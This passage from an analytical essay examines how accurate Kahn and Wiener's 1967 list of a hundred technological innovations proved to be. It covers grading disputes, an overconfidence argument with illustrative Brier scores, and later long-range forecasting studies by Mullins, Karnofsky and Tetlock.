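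Two simpler explanations compete with Albright's. The first is that some forecasts were worded in ways that made them easier to fulfill. "Pervasive business use of computers" is more likely to be counted as correct than an entry about a particular type of engine. Kott and Perconti's study partly tests this explanation, because they removed the vaguest statements and reworded the others for consistency. The information forecasts still scored higher, but by 22 percentage points, about half the gap in Albright's results. Some of that lead may still come from easy statements, since the study's forecasts ranged from wide use of computers on the battlefield to a combat vehicle that would move over rough ground without touching it.

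The second possible explanation is that the computing innovations were closer to completion in 1967. The panel's four favourites all extended working technology, and Kott and Perconti suspect that differences in maturity explain part of their result. Yet many of the failures were just as far along. Engineers had already set off nuclear explosions to move earth, and fuel cells had flown on NASA's Gemini spacecraft in 1965, but Kay still listed fuel-cell propulsion for ground transport among the failures in 1998. These technologies lacked a steep and lasting fall in cost. This evidence supports Albright's explanation over maturity alone, though wording probably accounts for part of the gap. A proper test would rate each entry for wording, maturity and cost trend before looking at the outcomes, and none of these studies did that.

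These studies also do not settle whether Kahn and Wiener were good judges of computing or simply hopeful about everything. Kay's account fits the second view. He argues that anyone who had projected the historical pace of change from 1966 would have overestimated progress in materials, transport and drugs, and underestimated it only in electronics. Kott and Perconti's collection has only a handful of negative forecasts, such as one that networks would be unable to distribute images on the battlefield, which is too few to test this.

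All of these hit rates also leave out the technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than their difficulties with vague wording, because an army can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from betting on one that never came. For the 1967 list, the closest thing to a count of such omissions is Krugman's remark, made from memory, that Kahn and Wiener missed nothing important. Someone could get a better count by asking historians of technology to name the most important innovations of 1967 to 2000 without showing them the list, and then checking how many are on it.

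## How Open Philanthropy and later reviews used the result

Open Philanthropy is a funder that practises "hits-based giving", which means backing projects that will probably fail but would do a great deal of good if they succeeded. Some of its grants may take decades to produce results. Choosing such projects involves forecasting, so in 2016 Muehlhauser began to study how well people had done at long-range forecasting and planning in the past. His page on Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list was an early result. He accepted the panel's grades and focused on how good a hit rate of 45% is.

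His first answer was that it is hard to tell. Nobody had polled experts in 1967 about the same hundred innovations, many of the entries are ambiguous, and the book is unclear about to what extent Kahn and Wiener meant to make forecasts. He still concluded that they had been "hugely overconfident". That conclusion doesn't require a poll because it compares how often they were right with how confident they said they were.

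### The argument for overconfidence

The argument runs as follows:

1. Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that gave each innovation "a great likelihood".
2. They called the 25 items in Table XIX "substantially less likely", at roughly even odds (17% to 83%).
3. If every item in Table XIX was less likely than every item in Table XVIII, each of the hundred must have stood above 83%.
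4. A figure of 90–95% fits this, so it was probably the share of the hundred that they expected to come true.
5. The panel passed about 45%, or half that share.

For comparison, Muehlhauser cites Lichtenstein and colleagues' 1982 review of calibration studies, which found that when untrained people say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions, they are right 70–80% of the time. On this reading, Kahn and Wiener did far worse. Muehlhauser found that plausible because he saw no sign that they had practised calibration or knew the research on it, and because forecasting 33 years ahead is probably harder than answering quiz questions.

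The third step is the weakest, because Kahn and Wiener may have been comparing the two tables as groups, in which case the probabilities could overlap. If a typical item in Table XIX had a probability of 50%, "substantially less likely" requires only that a typical item in Table XVIII had a much higher one, perhaps 75%.

Table XIX also provides evidence of overconfidence that doesn't depend on this step. Neither Krugman nor Richardson found a full hit among its 25 items. If Kahn and Wiener had given every item a one-in-six chance, the lowest probability in their range, they would have expected about four hits. The chance of getting none would have been about 1% if the items were independent. They are not fully independent, so the true chance is somewhat higher, but Kahn and Wiener were still very probably too hopeful about this table, whatever they meant by "90-95 per cent".

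### Weaker readings

Muehlhauser also considered a milder interpretation, that Kahn and Wiener may have meant that 90–95 of the hundred innovations each had "a great likelihood", perhaps something like 65% to 90%. He saw the appeal of this reading, because many entries are so radical and specific that it is hard to imagine anyone expecting nearly all of them. But he preferred the stronger reading because of the odds for Table XIX.

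On the milder reading, the entries that Kahn and Wiener endorsed would produce between 59 and 86 hits, plus any from the five or ten they did not endorse. The panel's total of 45 is too low, and so is Richardson's most generous total, 48. But if Hines's near misses count, his total of 74 is well within the range, and Kahn and Wiener were not overconfident about the list. On the stronger reading, every grader's total is too low, including Hines's 74.

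The book's disclaimer could remove the charge altogether. If Kahn and Wiener were not making predictions in the technology tables, they stated no confidence to test, and only the hit rate would remain. Some passages in the book support Muehlhauser's view that the disclaimer does not cover these tables. Kahn and Wiener explain that when they give a numerical range, they mean they would bet on it at odds such as two to one or twenty to one. They add that the odds show how sure they feel, not how educated the guess is. They evidently understood subjective probability, so they probably did not use the phrase "even money bets" loosely.

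In a separate essay from the same period, Kahn sorted the influences on the future into six groups, from stable ones such as climate to incalculable ones. He put technology in the second group, among things that change slowly. This suggests he thought technology was one of the more predictable parts of the future.

### Putting a score on the confidence

The **Brier score** measures how far stated probabilities are from what happened. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

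Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities for individual entries, so the uniform probabilities used here are only an illustration. The midpoint of the stronger reading is 92.5%, and with 45 hits in a hundred it gives

(45 × 0.075² + 55 × 0.925²) / 100 ≈ 0.47

The midpoint of the milder reading is 77.5%. The table shows how both do under the panel's count and under the strictest and most generous of the other counts:

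| Probability for every entry | 27 hits (Richardson, clear hits only) | 45 hits (Albright's panel) | 74 hits (Hines, with near misses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 77.5% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under either reading, Kahn and Wiener score worse on the panel's count than someone who gave every forecast a 50% chance, and better on Hines's most generous count. The choice of grader therefore matters at least as much as the interpretation of one sentence in the book.

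On the panel's count, most of the bad score comes from overconfidence rather than from failing to tell fields apart. Lowering every probability from 92.5% to 45% would have improved the score from 0.47 to just under 0.25. If the forecaster had also foreseen the gap Albright found, and given 80% to twenty computing entries and 36% to the other eighty, the score would have improved only a little further, to about 0.22.

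### Seven obstacles to learning from old forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) named Albright's study as one of the few systematic evaluations of long-range forecasts he had found. Kott and Perconti thought that only Albright's study and one by Parente and Anderson-Parente had accuracy data for horizons beyond 25 years. Muehlhauser gave seven reasons why he found it difficult to learn much from any of the evaluations, and some apply to Albright's more than others do.

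Imprecise wording is a serious problem for the list, as the 21 entries beginning with "New" show. Muehlhauser points out that graders can still mark a vague forecast if every reasonable interpretation gives the same answer, which is probably true of human hibernation. He also describes the remedy of naming the judges in advance and forecasting their verdict. Kahn and Wiener could not have known in 1967 who would be on Albright's judging panel or how strict its members would be.

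Some precise forecasts are hard to check because nobody kept suitable records. This problem affects the list less than it affects the figures elsewhere in the book. Kahn and Wiener forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the actual number, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

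Forecasters also rarely put numbers on their confidence. Kahn and Wiener did better than most, with one percentage for the list and odds for the second table. But because they gave a single percentage for a hundred entries, readers can't check whether the ones they were surest of came true more often.

Their incentives to be accurate were weak. Muehlhauser found no case in which anyone connected with the best-known long-range studies, or with their funders, had later checked the forecasts. Kahn and Wiener also added half of their list partly to show how easy it was to fill, which gave them little reason to be careful about each entry.

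The sixth obstacle is that few studies can show why some forecasts were more accurate than others. Albright compared fields after the event, so he could not separate the effect of steady trends from the effect of easier wording.

It is also unclear how closely old forecasts resemble a grantmaker's. Open Philanthropy's staff usually wrote theirs quickly while preparing a grant, and many had taken hours of calibration training. For the grants that depended on stable long-run trends continuing, Albright's result for computing may be more relevant than his overall 45%.

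### The missing baseline

The remaining obstacle, the lack of a baseline, weakens Albright's study the most. Muehlhauser suggests using a poll, a trend line, or the success rate of random guessing, which works when each question has a fixed set of answers. None of these is available for most of the list. A coin toss would give every entry a 50% chance, regardless of how likely human hibernation or home satellite broadcasts looked in 1967.

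Nobody can run the poll now, because everyone knows how things turned out. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on forecasting with AI, likewise points out that researchers who don't collect human forecasts when they create a modern test cannot "travel back in time" to get them.

The nearest substitute may be a 1964 RAND study by Gordon and Helmer, which collected experts' forecasts of future developments. Some of its subjects, such as reliable weather forecasts and a central data store, also appear on Kahn and Wiener's list, so someone could compare the overlapping forecasts to see whether the experts were equally hopeful. The overall success rates are less useful because the two documents asked different questions. Mullins counted about a sixth of 61 forecasts from the RAND study and 12 of 32 from *The Year 2000* as successful, but this gap does not show that Kahn and Wiener were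 better forecasters.

### The study Open Philanthropy commissioned

Muehlhauser considered grading more old forecasts himself but decided the results would not justify the effort, so he commissioned Mullins's study instead. In a note on Open Philanthropy's site, he explains that he preferred serious documents that were written for demanding readers, expressed varying degrees of confidence, and showed some awareness of how hard long-range forecasting is.

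Mullins's team started with 17 documents and dropped one that only repeated other people's forecasts. They extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and set aside eight that they could not assess. They then looked for evidence of whether and when each event had happened, normally from at least two sources, and found enough for 435. The success rates for the five methods with more than ten forecasts were:

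| Method | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

Mullins concluded that trend analysis was more accurate than expert opinion. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report. The difference in accuracy could be due to the documents rather than the methods.

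She also compared each method with random guessing, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time under her 30% rule for timing. This estimate assumed horizons of up to 36 years and events spread evenly over 59 years. Her report says that every method beat this figure, but the test does not support that, because it presumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for strong evidence against it. Expert opinion passed with a success rate of 17%, after the removal of a few outliers. Quantitative trend analysis, at 49%, did look clearly better than guessing. Muehlhauser did not find the guessing model convincing.

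He mainly objected that the study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, forecasters described the network of deep-space antennas that would exist in 1985. The description was correct, but the network already existed in 1972, so the team marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. Other forecasts don't fit the rule, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

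Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, though he thought other researchers could regrade its forecasts with a better method. Asking whether an innovation had arrived by 2000, as Albright did, avoids this particular problem.

### A more favourable view of futurists

Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, used the evidence to answer critics of his argument that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The critics had replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Most of the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35%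 of the time.

Holden Karnofsky mentions Albright's study in an appendix, through Muehlhauser's summary. On his blog, Cold Takes, he describes the existing research as broadly consistent with his view "(though mostly ambiguous)". He chose not to assess how confident Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had been, because he cared more about whether they had made some correct, non-obvious predictions. By that standard, a hit rate of 45% could be respectable even if Kahn and Wiener expected 90%, though overconfidence would still matter to anyone who had relied on their probabilities.

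Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty, from already generally known to not suggested by any existing trend. This partly makes up for the lack of a baseline, but the raters already knew the outcomes. Karnofsky accepts that there is no clear benchmark and that others may judge the same record differently. Dan Luu, for example, argued that futurists' record is quite bad and counts against current efforts to plan for the distant future, according to the forum post *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

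Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether language models could do this kind of grading more cheaply. In one Asimov article, a model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave seven of them the same score as Arb had. Today's models would probably do better than the early ones Spicer tested. Spicer considers the Brier score inappropriate for such predictions, so there is good reason to treat the scores for the 1967 list as an illustration only.

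### Long-range forecasts with probabilities

In March 2023 Muehlhauser updated his 2019 review with a link to a study that he had encouraged and Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) graded forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters gave explicit probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

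The study has two baselines. One always predicts no change, and the other always gives the share of events that in fact happened, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts:

| Subject | Events that happened | Always "no change" | Actual share | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
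| Borders | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All these scores are much better than Kahn and Wiener's 0.47, but largely because the events were so rare that someone who always predicted "no change" would also have scored well. The useful comparison is within each row. Specialists on nuclear weapons had half the error of the better baseline, while specialists on borders did no better than other forecasters.

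Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of success. The groups were small, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. The study therefore shows that some 25-year forecasts can beat a baseline, but it doesn't show how accurate long-range forecasts typically are.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a 2024 reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the score for forecasts about borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the difference depends on how regular the causes are, since building a bomb requires well-defined steps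 but borders change for many unrelated reasons. Albright's explanation for computing also relies on a regular process, the steady improvement of components.

More recent work collects probabilities before the outcomes are known. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Future graders will be able to compare the two groups on the same questions, which nobody can do for the 1967 list.

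Expressing forecasts as probabilities does not by itself solve the other problems. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that forecasters of human-level AI still had too few resolved forecasts to check their calibration. Forecasts also depend heavily on definitions. In one survey, the median expert estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), which began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence, warns that a long record of test scores may not measure a single stable quantity.

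Sarma and colleagues, writing for Kahn's former employer RAND, advise planners to use such forecasts to prepare for a range of futures rather than to settle on a date. Kahn and Wiener defended their book similarly in 1967, writing that they wanted to help policymakers "deal with whatever future actually arises".
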